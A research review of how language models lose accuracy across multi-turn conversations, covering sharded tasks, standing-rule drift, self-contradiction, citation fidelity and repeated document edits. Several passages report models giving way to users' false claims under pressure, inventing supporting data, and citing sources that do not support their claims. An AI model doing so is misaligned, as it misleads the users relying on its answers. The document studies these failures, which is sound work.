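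The last proposed cause is wordiness. For each model and instruction, Laban and Hayashi ranked the ten conversations by the average length of the replies. On code, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. Across all six tasks the difference was smaller, 40.7 against 35.6, and on actions the conversations with longer replies scored higher. Comparing runs of the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't establish that long replies cause the lower scores. Long replies may introduce bad assumptions, or a conversation that has already gone wrong may need more explanation.

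All four explanations come from patterns in finished conversations. When Laban and Hayashi intervened by telling models in advance that the instructions would probably be incomplete and spread over several turns, scores rose by only about 1%. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped more but did not restore the full score.

### Two turns are enough

Most instructions in the main experiment have only a few pieces, and a real user might combine some of them in one message. To test whether the number of messages matters, Laban and Hayashi took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and merged the pieces into one to seven messages, keeping the information and difficulty the same. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's was 32 with one message, 45 with two, 65 with three, and between 53 and 59 with four or more.

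The largest jump for GPT-4o therefore came between one message and two. These 31 instructions were more complex than average, which may be why splitting them into just two messages did so much harm. GPT-4o became less reliable with more messages, but its aptitude was no lower with eight (90) than with two (87).

The main experiment compares a task given all at once with the same task given in pieces. It does not compare early turns with late ones, so it cannot show that reasoning declines over a conversation. A loss that appears in the second turn is also not evidence about the effect of length. All the conversations fit within 20,000 tokens, and for every task except summaries they typically stayed under 8,000. Other researchers have tried dialogues of 100 turns, which are better suited to studying length.

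Splitting a task across turns does not lower scores on every task. In a small extra test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents that arrived two sentences at a time. On a measure of overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 with the whole document at once, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 42 either way. A new sentence leaves the translation of the earlier ones intact. Laban and Hayashi expect losses mainly on tasks like the snowball problem, where a new detail such as the melting changes the whole answer.

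### Whether the fault lies in guessing the user's intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance drops but dispute the cause. They argue that guessing early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion. They attribute the drop instead to the model misinterpreting the user's later messages. If the model has made a wrong assumption and the user adds another detail without correcting it, the model may take the user's silence as approval.

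They divide success into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor is the chance of a given reply once the task is clear, and the second is the chance that the model reads the conversation as asking for that task. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second factor gets worse in a conversation. When a request is ambiguous, a model falls back on what an average user would want, and Liu and colleagues conclude that bigger models or better training alone can't fix this.

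To test the idea, the researchers put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator read the conversation and rewrote it as one complete request, which the assistant then answered. It followed a short list of rules that another model had derived from pairs of examples. Each pair contained a failed conversation and a successful single-message version of the same task. The experiment used the four right-or-wrong tasks, with the pieces in a logical order to rule out a confusing sequence as the cause of failures.

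| Model | Full instruction | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. With GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues also tried a running summary, which scored only 54.7, and Mem0, a tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, which scored only 56.5. Simple forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, because if it were, reminders of the facts should have helped much more.

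However, the experiment does not show that misread intent is the cause. One of the mediator's rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so the assistant receives a complete request with no trace of its earlier mistakes, much as in the concatenated condition. The gain could come from a better reading of the user, from the absence of old answers, or from having everything in one message.

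The theoretical argument also has a gap. Missing information can explain why a model says 3 hours before it hears about the melting, but not why it fails to correct itself afterwards, when the history contains every detail and the concatenated condition shows that the model can use them all. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant loss of about 60% across weak and strong models as a sign that scale won't help, but in Laban and Hayashi's results, 60% is roughly the share of the score that models kept, so they lost about 40%.

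Their stronger criticism is that the simulated user gives the next detail without objecting to a wrong assumption, where a real person might say, "No, you've forgotten that they melt." Laban and Hayashi believe that real conversations go worse than their simulations, because real users are less orderly and may never supply all the details. But real users also correct mistakes, so it isn't clear whether real conversations go better or worse than simulated ones.

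### Dialogues with nothing left to guess

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) comes close to testing whether guesses about missing details explain all of the loss. If they do, the loss should disappear when the model already has everything it needs and has not yet tried to answer. The benchmark has eight travel tasks, such as adding up ticket prices, finding the last train that arrives before sunset and choosing the shortest walking route. The model gets each problem both as a plain question with the data attached and as the last message in a conversation with a travel assistant, where the same data appear as the results of earlier searches. The earlier turns are fixed in advance, so they contain no premature answers by the model itself.

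Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 when asked the plain question. All of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did significantly worse in the dialogue. The original version of the study covered eight models, and Kartáč and colleagues report the same consistent gap for nine in the version for ACL 2026, a leading language technology conference.

In the paper's opening example, the sun sets at 7:57pm. Given the question on its own, the model picks the correct train, the 5:59pm. In the dialogue, it recommends a 7:59pm train that will arrive "before sunset (9:20pm)" but gives the arrival time as 9:27pm. The sunset time is wrong, and the train would arrive after it anyway. The model then offers to book the tickets. This is a good example of fluent prose with failed reasoning, though nobody in the study rated the replies for fluency.

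Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Adding a few turns to the plain question lowered scores, and merging the dialogue into one message raised them. Removing the search tools often raised scores too. Telling the model to act as a travel assistant lowered scores for about half the models, even without a dialogue. The turns had the most prominent effect, but the tools and the assistant role clearly also contribute to the difference in scores between a bare question and a working chatbot.

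Models also wrote much shorter replies in the dialogue, often giving an answer first and a justification afterwards, sometimes with invented data to support it. This seems to contradict Laban and Hayashi, who found that longer replies went with lower scores. The explanation may be that a long reply leaves more room for assumptions when details are missing, but more room for the steps of the calculation when all the data are available. An instruction to take more time over reasoning improved some models but did not make their replies longer. Kartáč and colleagues considered reasoning models too slow and expensive for live dialogue, so the result may not hold for models that work through a problem before they reply.

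### Newer models and users who change their minds

In 2026, Laban and his team repeated the test with all six tasks on newer models, from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss had shrunk to 33%, from 39% for the original 15 models, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new test as comparing sharded with concatenated instructions, while the original 39% is relative to the full instruction. Relative to concatenated instructions, the original loss would have been about 36%.

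*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extended the original test to users who revise or redirect a task partway through, and found substantial losses across model families. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of changing a request from the effect of merely talking about it.

The experiment used 414 of Laban and Hayashi's right-or-wrong problems. In one, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. After the user mentions the 4 bags, the conversation takes one of four paths. In the first, it continues normally. In the second, the user asks two neutral questions, such as why the number of bags matters for the result. In the third and fourth, the user suggests 2 bags instead, then either accepts the change, which makes the answer $150, or rejects it,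 which leaves the answer at $300. The table gives average accuracy for eight models.

| Version of the task | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Neutral questions | – | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Splitting the task lowered the score by 36.3 percentage points. Unlike Laban and Hayashi, Chen and colleagues score only the final reply, so a correct answer earlier in the conversation doesn't count. The limit on reply length can't explain the drop, because it was higher in the conversations (4,096 tokens) than with a single message (1,000).

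The neutral questions lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points. This effect is much smaller, but it is better evidence that reasoning gets worse as a conversation goes on, because the extra turns add neither information nor requirements. In a longer version with four models, four pairs of neutral questions lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and four rejected proposals lowered it by 20.8. In both cases, the first pair of messages caused the largest drop.

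Rejected proposals lowered accuracy more than accepted ones, even though a rejected proposal leaves the problem unchanged. For example, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus and then withdraws the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, calculates with $0.90 anyway and answers $8. Among problems that models solved without an interruption but failed after a rejection, 60% of the wrong replies contained the rejected content. Splitting the conversation into turns doesn't account for the whole drop, because accuracy also fell, by 7.5 points, when the proposal and its rejection were in one message.

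Code was again the exception. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept at least 85% accuracy on all four paths. But Claude Sonnet 5, also a recent model, scored 88% on code without an interruption and 58% after the neutral questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made some models more robust on code.

The database and actions results are harder to interpret. Without an interruption, five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database problems, although they differ greatly in strength. On actions, the small and dated Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.8%, well above GPT-5.6 Luna's 41.3%. When such different models get such similar scores, or the weakest scores highest, something in the test may be lowering the scores. The last reply may deal only with the user's last message, which would count as a failure even if the model had understood the whole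 task. The 36.3-point average includes these results, so it may overstate the loss of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also trained four of the smaller models to answer at the end of a conversation as they would if given the complete, current task in one message. Average accuracy over the four paths rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. This gain is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' view that better training alone can't close the gap, although the models still had difficulty with rejected proposals after training.

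## Tests of constraint tracking and self-contradiction over many turns

Chen and colleagues' results with inserted neutral questions suggest that extra turns alone can do some harm, but most of their conversations were short. Researchers test how long a model keeps to a requirement by stating it once, moving on to other subjects, and checking later replies against it.

### Scoring a standing instruction

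Suppose a user opens with "Answer in at most 100 words" and asks how to prepare a vegetable bed. The user then asks about slugs, watering and a neighbour's hedge without mentioning length again. At turn 6 the user adds a second rule, no bullet points. Four of the replies might score as follows.

| Turn | Rules in force | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 85 words | success |
| 5 | 100 words | 140 words | failure |
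| 6 | 100 words, no bullets | 90 words, with bullets | failure |
| 7 | 100 words, no bullets | 95 words of plain prose | success |

A reply succeeds only if it keeps every rule in force at that turn, so the reply at turn 6 fails even though its length is right. Each turn gets its own verdict, which means a model can fail and then recover. Running many such conversations gives an accuracy for each turn:

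accuracy at turn t = conversations with a successful reply at turn t / all conversations

### Fifty turns under five kinds of rule

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The researchers took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Always say 'Thank you for asking' at the end" from real chats. They used language models to help discard rules that suited only certain tasks, that judges couldn't agree on, or that models would follow without being told. A simulated user asks 50 questions that fit an invented person's day. No question depends on the answer to an earlier one, so the task itself doesn't get harder as the conversation goes on.

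Each conversation follows one of five regimes. The user gives one rule in the first message in Single and three in Tuples. In Replace, the user replaces the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. In Add, the user starts with one rule and adds another every five or ten turns, up to three. In Everything, the user adds and replaces rules at random points.

Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and one commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. The table shows the change in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points. The Replace and Add figures are for the ten-turn versions of those tests.

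| Regime | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | −26.1 | −10.5 | −4.5 to −54.5 |
| Tuples | −37.5 | −24.4 | −16.5 to −62.0 |
| Replace | −22.7 | −11.5 | −7.5 to −45.5 |
| Add | −65.4 | −40.0 | −40.0 to −93.5 |
| Everything | −27.2 | −9.0 | −9.0 to −48.0 |

The paper reports an average drop of 26% across all eleven models in Single, and a drop of "up to 12%" for Gemini across Single, Replace and Everything. Both figures are in percentage points. The abstract's smaller figures also seem to describe Gemini rather than the typical model.

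Accuracy fell in Add partly because a reply at turn 50 has to satisfy three rules and a reply at turn 1 only one. But it also fell by 37.5 points in Tuples, which has three rules throughout. From the turn when Add introduces its third rule, both regimes have three rules in force, and accuracy was lower in Add. Models therefore seem to handle rules better when given them all at once, as Laban and Hayashi found for the pieces of a task.

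The judge, gpt-oss-120b, probably made the absolute scores somewhat too low. On test replies with known answers, it caught 98.8% of violations but wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant replies. It is unlikely to have caused the downward trend, because it checks one reply against one rule at a time, without the conversation history.

Lost text is a more serious concern, because the oldest messages dropped out when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, and in Single the only rule is in the first message. Conversations with gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the models tested, averaged 95,000 tokens in Single, and some models did exceed their context windows. In Everything, however, the current rules were never more than 15 turns old, and gpt-oss-120b still lost 41 points, so missing text can't be the main explanation.

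### What the recovery says about the cause

In Replace, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level whenever a new rule arrived, even at turn 41, so a long history did not by itself make models bad at following instructions. The decline depends largely on how far back the rule is, which suggests that users can recover much of the lost accuracy by repeating the rule.

The history does have some effect, though, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn. The last replacement in the ten-turn version comes at turn 41, so the average loss of 22.7 points built up over about nine turns. Single lost only slightly more over 49 turns. Late in a conversation, the input includes dozens of the model's own replies written under rules that no longer apply, and these may lead it to follow the old rules again. The growing length of the input could also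 be responsible, and SEQUOR can't separate the two explanations.

Canaverde and colleagues removed rules that models follow unprompted, so most of the remaining rules, such as "Include grammar mistakes" and "Talk in 3rd person", push a model away from its normal style. A model that stops following such a rule presumably returns to its usual polished prose, so a failed reply may well read more smoothly than a successful one, though nobody rated the fluency of these replies.

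### Three failure types in shorter dialogues

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, AAAI 2026) tests models on three tasks, each given both as a single message and as a dialogue of up to 16 turns. In the first, the model must keep every answer to five sentences, even though the last question invites a long one. In the second, it must pick the right tool for a request, such as weather or stock prices, while the user jumps between topics. In the third, it must extract the final date, time and party size of a restaurant booking after the user has chatted about other things or changed plans. GPT-5 wrote the dialogues.

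The table gives accuracy with a single message and then in a dialogue.

| Task | Average of 9 models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence limit | 80% → 39% | 96% → 63% | 93% → 24% | 96% → 89% |
| Choice of tool | 99.9% → 77% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| Booking details | 98% → 86% | 100% → 86% | 96% → 84% | 100% → 89% |

Myung describes one typical failure for each task. In "instruction drift", the model stops following a standing rule. For example, after ten turns of unrelated chat, one model answered a question about the Byzantine Empire in thirteen sentences. In "intent confusion", a model that has just chosen the stock tool chooses it again when the user asks about the weather in Paris. In "contextual overwriting", the model replaces the right detail with a nearby one.

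In the paper's example of overwriting, a user books a table for 7pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6pm, and then changes the party size to four. The paper lists 7pm as the model's error and 6pm as the correct answer, although the user plainly wanted 7pm. The two columns may just have been swapped in print, but if the answer key is wrong, some answers counted as errors on this task were correct.

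These results show that a rule is harder to keep when it isn't next to the question, but they don't show a steady decline over turns. Myung argues that length is not the dominant factor and cites 96% accuracy at ten turns for the sentence limit, but that number appears in the results for tool choice. The breakdown for the sentence limit covers only six lengths, and its accuracy of 40% at five turns, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven is too erratic to support a conclusion. The tool results support the argument better. Accuracy stayed between 74% and 82% at nearly every length from 6 to 15 turns, but fell from 98% to 64% as the number of tools in play rose from two to five.

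Newer models still fail when dialogues are long and requirements interact. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 configurations of recent models on 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user complains early about cat hair on the sofa and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A reply that suggests lilies reads well, but lilies are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues selected the 209 dialogues from 1,340 candidates, partly for difficulty, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in daily use.

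They also checked 1,875 real dialogues from a pool already likely to contain problems. Of the 1,354 with a substantive fault, 47.5% had one of the six kinds the benchmark tests, such as overlooking an early detail, using an outdated value or acting before the user's conditions are met. Most of the rest had fabrications, tool failures or gaps in knowledge, which can just as easily happen in a single exchange.

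### Evidence of stability

The clearest null result comes from *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations of four to ten user turns. A program checked whether the final reply followed rules such as putting a keyword at an exact position. Accuracy on individual rules showed no trend with conversation length, and models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules stated just before the final reply.

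Models passed fewer tasks as the number of rules rose, from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. They met each individual rule about equally often (33% to 40% of the time) however many there were, so the pass rate fell mostly because a task counted as passed only if the model met every rule. Xu and colleagues instead describe the difficulty as satisfying several rules at once.

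This seems to conflict with SEQUOR, and the difference between 10 turns and 50 can't fully explain it, because accuracy in Replace fell within ten turns of each new rule. A more promising explanation is who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them in advance, and the model under test wrote only the last one. In SEQUOR, each model wrote all its own replies, and a model that has broken a rule once may copy that mistake in later replies. The two tests also use different rules and mostly different models, so this explanation is a guess.

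*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models over 60 turns, or about half an hour of interaction. The model reads a stream of text from a user's work, lessons or daily life and decides at each step whether the user needs help. Its score is the average of its accuracy on turns where help is needed and its accuracy on turns where it isn't, so a model that always stays silent scores 50.

| Model | Turns 1–4 | Turns 9–12 | Turns 57–60 |
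|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 89.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.7 | 80.5 | 70.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 59.5 | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.2 | 55.9 | 48.7 |

Several models improved at first, which Xie and colleagues call a warm-up effect in large models. A few turns of context probably help a model work out what the user is doing. Xie and colleagues also report that smaller models decline more clearly, but the numbers only partly support this. Gemini 3 Flash lost 14.8 points between the first four turns and the last four, almost as many as GPT-5 Mini and far more than Claude Haiku 4.5.

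DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Flash did not decline, but both scored close to what a model would get by always staying silent, so their scores had little room to fall. DeepSeek recognised only about a third of the moments when help was needed, early and late alike. The best evidence of stability at a high level comes from Xie and colleagues' own system, IntentFlow, which they trained for this task and gave a separate memory. Its score fell only from 86.1 to 81.8.

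A decline can also stop. On the real patient questions in *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-4o and Gemini dropped at the first follow-up and then levelled off, while Llama got worse at every turn. The results for later turns are less reliable, since only 40 of the 238 threads reached the fifth follow-up. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a plateau. It measures drift as the difference between a model's word probabilities and those of a reference model that stays on the goal, and derives conditions under which this difference settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. Performance at that level could still be poor, and a difference in wording is not necessarily an error.

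### When a model contradicts itself

A self-contradiction conflicts with something the model wrote earlier, rather than with a rule the user set. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, lists several kinds, including conflicting cost figures, incompatible travel tips and advice that goes against earlier guidance. *RankJudge* (2026) generates flawed conversations to test model judges, and its contradictions are meant to shift a qualifier, so that "primary factor" in one reply becomes "one of several factors" in a later one. These are much harder to spot because each reply sounds reasonable, and a reader has to remember both to notice the conflict.

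It is hard to measure how often models contradict themselves because automatic detection is unreliable. *VISTA* (2025) tested detection on 250 dialogues in which a model's reply contradicts an earlier one and 250 without a contradiction. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of contradictions found with the share of flags that were correct. DeepSeek-V3 scored 34.6 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6. In another case, a model found 94.4% of the contradictions, but only 51.9% of its flags were correct. Flagging every dialogue would have done about as well, since half of them contain a contradiction.

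*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* checks answers with a solver, a program that tests logical conditions exactly, instead of having a model judge them. In its puzzles, each message adds rules to a timetable, a seating plan or a logic grid, and the system collects the rules in a running list. The solver tests whether any answer could satisfy the whole list and whether the model's answer does. The paper calls it a contradiction when no answer could satisfy the list, and drift when one could but the model's answer breaks a rule. In an example of drift, the system has recorded that Bob isn't available on Tuesday, but the model schedules him for Tuesday anyway.

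Drift accounted for 98% to 100% of the errors that remained after the model received feedback and up to two more attempts. The paper concludes that models rarely contradict themselves and instead forget. Both claims are overstated. The user's rules are designed to be compatible, so the recorded list can become impossible to satisfy only if the system records something the user didn't ask for. The model also receives the earlier rules again with each new message, so it hasn't forgotten them. The experiment still shows that checking the recorded rules for consistency would miss nearly all of these errors.

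Neither these puzzles nor the collected examples show whether a model contradicts its earlier statements more often at turn 40 than at turn 5. Kartáč and colleagues found that self-contradiction was one of eight common types of failure on the travel questions that models got wrong only in the dialogue. This links self-contradiction to dialogue, but doesn't show whether it becomes more frequent as the dialogue gets longer.

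### Giving way to the user

A model can also reverse itself because the user objects. This is a different failure, since the latest message causes it and it can happen as early as the second turn. The user may be right, so a reversal is wrong only if the model changes its answer without a good reason.

In the early experiments of *Are You Sure?* (2023), a simulated user challenged ten models on their text classifications. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17%. Later models vary widely. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), simply asking "Are you sure?" made Llama 3.3 70B change its answer in 93.9% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 25.3%, though a more assertive rebuttal raised GPT-4o-mini's figure to 71.0%. The paper advises users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as something to evaluate.

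A model that accepts a user's false statement may never have known it was false. One experiment, which the researchers describe in Stuff (2026), checked for this. A model first generated true and false statements about a film or book, then judged in a separate interaction which were true. The researchers then casually mentioned one of the false statements, for example by saying how much they loved a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false, so ignorance can't explain those cases.

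Persistent pressure makes matters worse, according to research reviewed in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026). *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered only 27.32% of a set of difficult exam questions under sustained misleading persuasion. The number of turns and the amount of pressure increase together in these tests, so they can't show that a long but friendly conversation would lower accuracy as much.

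*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that tested how seven models responded to repetition and argument in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm false statements that the user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade with increasingly argumentative messages, but this ranking is doubtful because it came mainly from sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

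Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation. The researchers call this "reverberation". It is a self-contradiction, but it occurred while the user was repeating falsehoods, so it is weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody misleads it. However, four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance.

Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, says the same flaws have persisted over the three years of the work. But all seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study doesn't show whether current ones share them. Even among newer systems, responses to a challenge seem to depend partly on the model. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) analysed four-turn conversations in which users or models try to correct a misunderstanding, and found that each model was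 unreliable in its own way.

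## Fidelity to sources over follow-up questions and repeated edits

A reply can follow every rule the user has set and still misreport the document it cites. Source fidelity matters most in long exchanges where the model answers a series of questions with references or makes repeated edits to a document that should otherwise stay intact. Recent models make many errors in both tasks, but it is less clear that they get worse at either as the exchange goes on.

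### Real references that don't support the claim

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests cited answers with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, and a second language model writes the follow-up questions after reading the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the text.

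A model judge then splits each reply into single claims, each with its reference, and searches the web for the source. It downloads the full text, including PDFs, and compares the relevant passages with the claim, whereas older judges of this kind rely on the short snippets in search results. A claim fails if its reference doesn't exist or has wrong details, or if the source doesn't fully support it.

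In one example, a model cites SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and gets all the details of the reference right. But it adds that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A user who looked up the reference would find a real paper and would have to read it to discover the mistake.

The table gives failure rates on the research questions, as a percentage of claims.

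| Model | Reference wrong | Claim not supported | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |

The two failures overlap, because a claim with an invented source usually has no support either. Subtracting the wrong references from the total leaves about 46% of the claims by GPT-5.2 and about 23% of those by Opus 4.5, both with web search. These claims correctly cite a real source that doesn't support them. Web search therefore removes most of the errors that a user could catch by looking up the reference, but leaves many that a user could catch only by reading the source.

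Some of these errors are due to the tools. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the judge could open these but the models couldn't open them from their search results. The models still wrote about details they couldn't check, but a better search tool might have prevented some of the errors. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. The lower rate for Opus 4.5 may therefore be partly due to easier sources, as well as more careful use of them.

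The judge is accurate enough to support the contrast between the two kinds of failure. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content. The sample is small and comes from one field, but errors at this rate could not account for the gap between 6.4% and 51.6%.

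Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average failure rate across the four fields, at 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had 38.2%. Fan and colleagues designed the questions to be hard and to call for little-known details, so these are not everyday error rates.

### Opposite trends over three turns

In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rises over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context. As evidence, they report the share of wrong references from the first turn that reappear later in the research conversations, which ranges from 3.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

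Models do repeat their own mistakes, but not often enough to explain much of the rise. For six of the seven models in the count, at least 87% of the wrong references never reappeared. An early mistake could also cause later errors that this count doesn't include, for example if it introduces a false premise that the model later supports with a different reference.

The questions may also get harder. The model that writes the legal follow-ups is instructed to ask a specific question that builds on the discussion so far, and specific questions tend to call for details that few texts contain. A side experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that models do worst on such details. They asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to guess about the obscure ones and to decline to answer about the invented ones. Fan and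 colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves faint traces in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right.

In programming, the failure rate falls over the three turns, and here Fan and colleagues do attribute the change to the questions. A conversation starts with a broad request to build something and moves on to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A narrow request gives the model fewer chances to make the errors the judge looks for in code, such as installing a package that doesn't exist or calling a function that its library doesn't have.

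The scoring probably strengthens this trend. In programming, the judge doesn't count claims but fails a whole reply if it contains a single invention. Suppose each function call has a 2% chance of being invented. A reply with twenty calls would fail 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a reply with five calls only 10%. If later replies are shorter, they will fail less often even if the model invents calls at the same rate. The questions also change from turn to turn, so neither trend is good evidence that the model's reliability changes.

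### Whether follow-up questions are simply harder

*ThReadMed-QA* includes an experiment on this problem, using questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. Each thread has at least two follow-up questions. The model receives the patient's messages one at a time, along with its own earlier replies, and GPT-4o compares each reply with the physician's. For full marks, a reply must match the physician's explanation, next steps and level of urgency, and include any warnings the physician gave. The model never sees the physician's answer to the question it is answering, so the score measures correctness rather than source fidelity.

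All five models scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening question. GPT-5 dropped to 64.3 on the first follow-up and scored 61.4 on the third to fifth, slightly above its score on the second. The researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with the physician's answers, which should undo the decline if the models' own mistakes had caused it.

| Model | Opening question | Second follow-up, model's own replies in history | Second follow-up, physician's replies in history |
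|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

The physician's replies made the scores worse for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama. Claude Haiku improved slightly, and the difference for Gemini could be due to chance. The paper concludes that most of the decline comes from harder questions. It calculates that difficulty explains 156% of GPT-5's drop, because the score fell 25.2 points with the physician's replies in the history and only 16.2 with the model's own.

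The experiment is good evidence that earlier mistakes are not the main cause. It is weaker evidence that difficulty is, because the paper infers this by ruling out other causes. The second follow-up also comes two turns after the opening question, and Kartáč and colleagues found that adding a few turns can lower scores even when the question is unchanged. A direct test of difficulty would give the model each follow-up in a single message with all the facts needed to answer it.

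The physicians' replies may also have lowered scores because they were short, averaging 62 words compared with 386 for GPT-5. A model with two brief answers in its history may write another brief one and leave out a warning required for full marks.

Even so, some late messages are clearly harder to answer well by this standard. A patient may write only "That makes sense", and the physician may respond by explaining when to seek urgent care. A model that replies with reassurance can then score zero. Failing to volunteer that advice is a weakness in a medical assistant, but it is a different weakness from losing track of the conversation.

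Wrong answers also came in clusters. GPT-5's next reply was completely wrong 38.6% of the time after a completely wrong reply, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct one. The clusters could be a cascade, in which one failure sets off the next, as the paper describes them, or they could appear because some patients had more difficult problems than others. The second explanation seems more likely for GPT-5, since correct replies in the history did not help. The inconsistency matters more to the patient than its cause, and in 27.7% of Claude Haiku's conversations, at least one reply was fully correct and at least one was completely wrong.

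All these scores depend on GPT-4o, which also graded its own answers. The paper leaves a comparison with physicians' ratings to future work.

### Twenty edits to one document

In editing, the original document is a fixed standard for judging the result. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses this standard in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. The model edits a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need.

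Marking an edit normally requires a correct version for comparison, which an expert would have to write. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One instruction tells the model to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. The next tells it to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the ledger it started from. If s is the original, t the edited version and ŝ the result of reversing the edit, then

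s → t → ŝ

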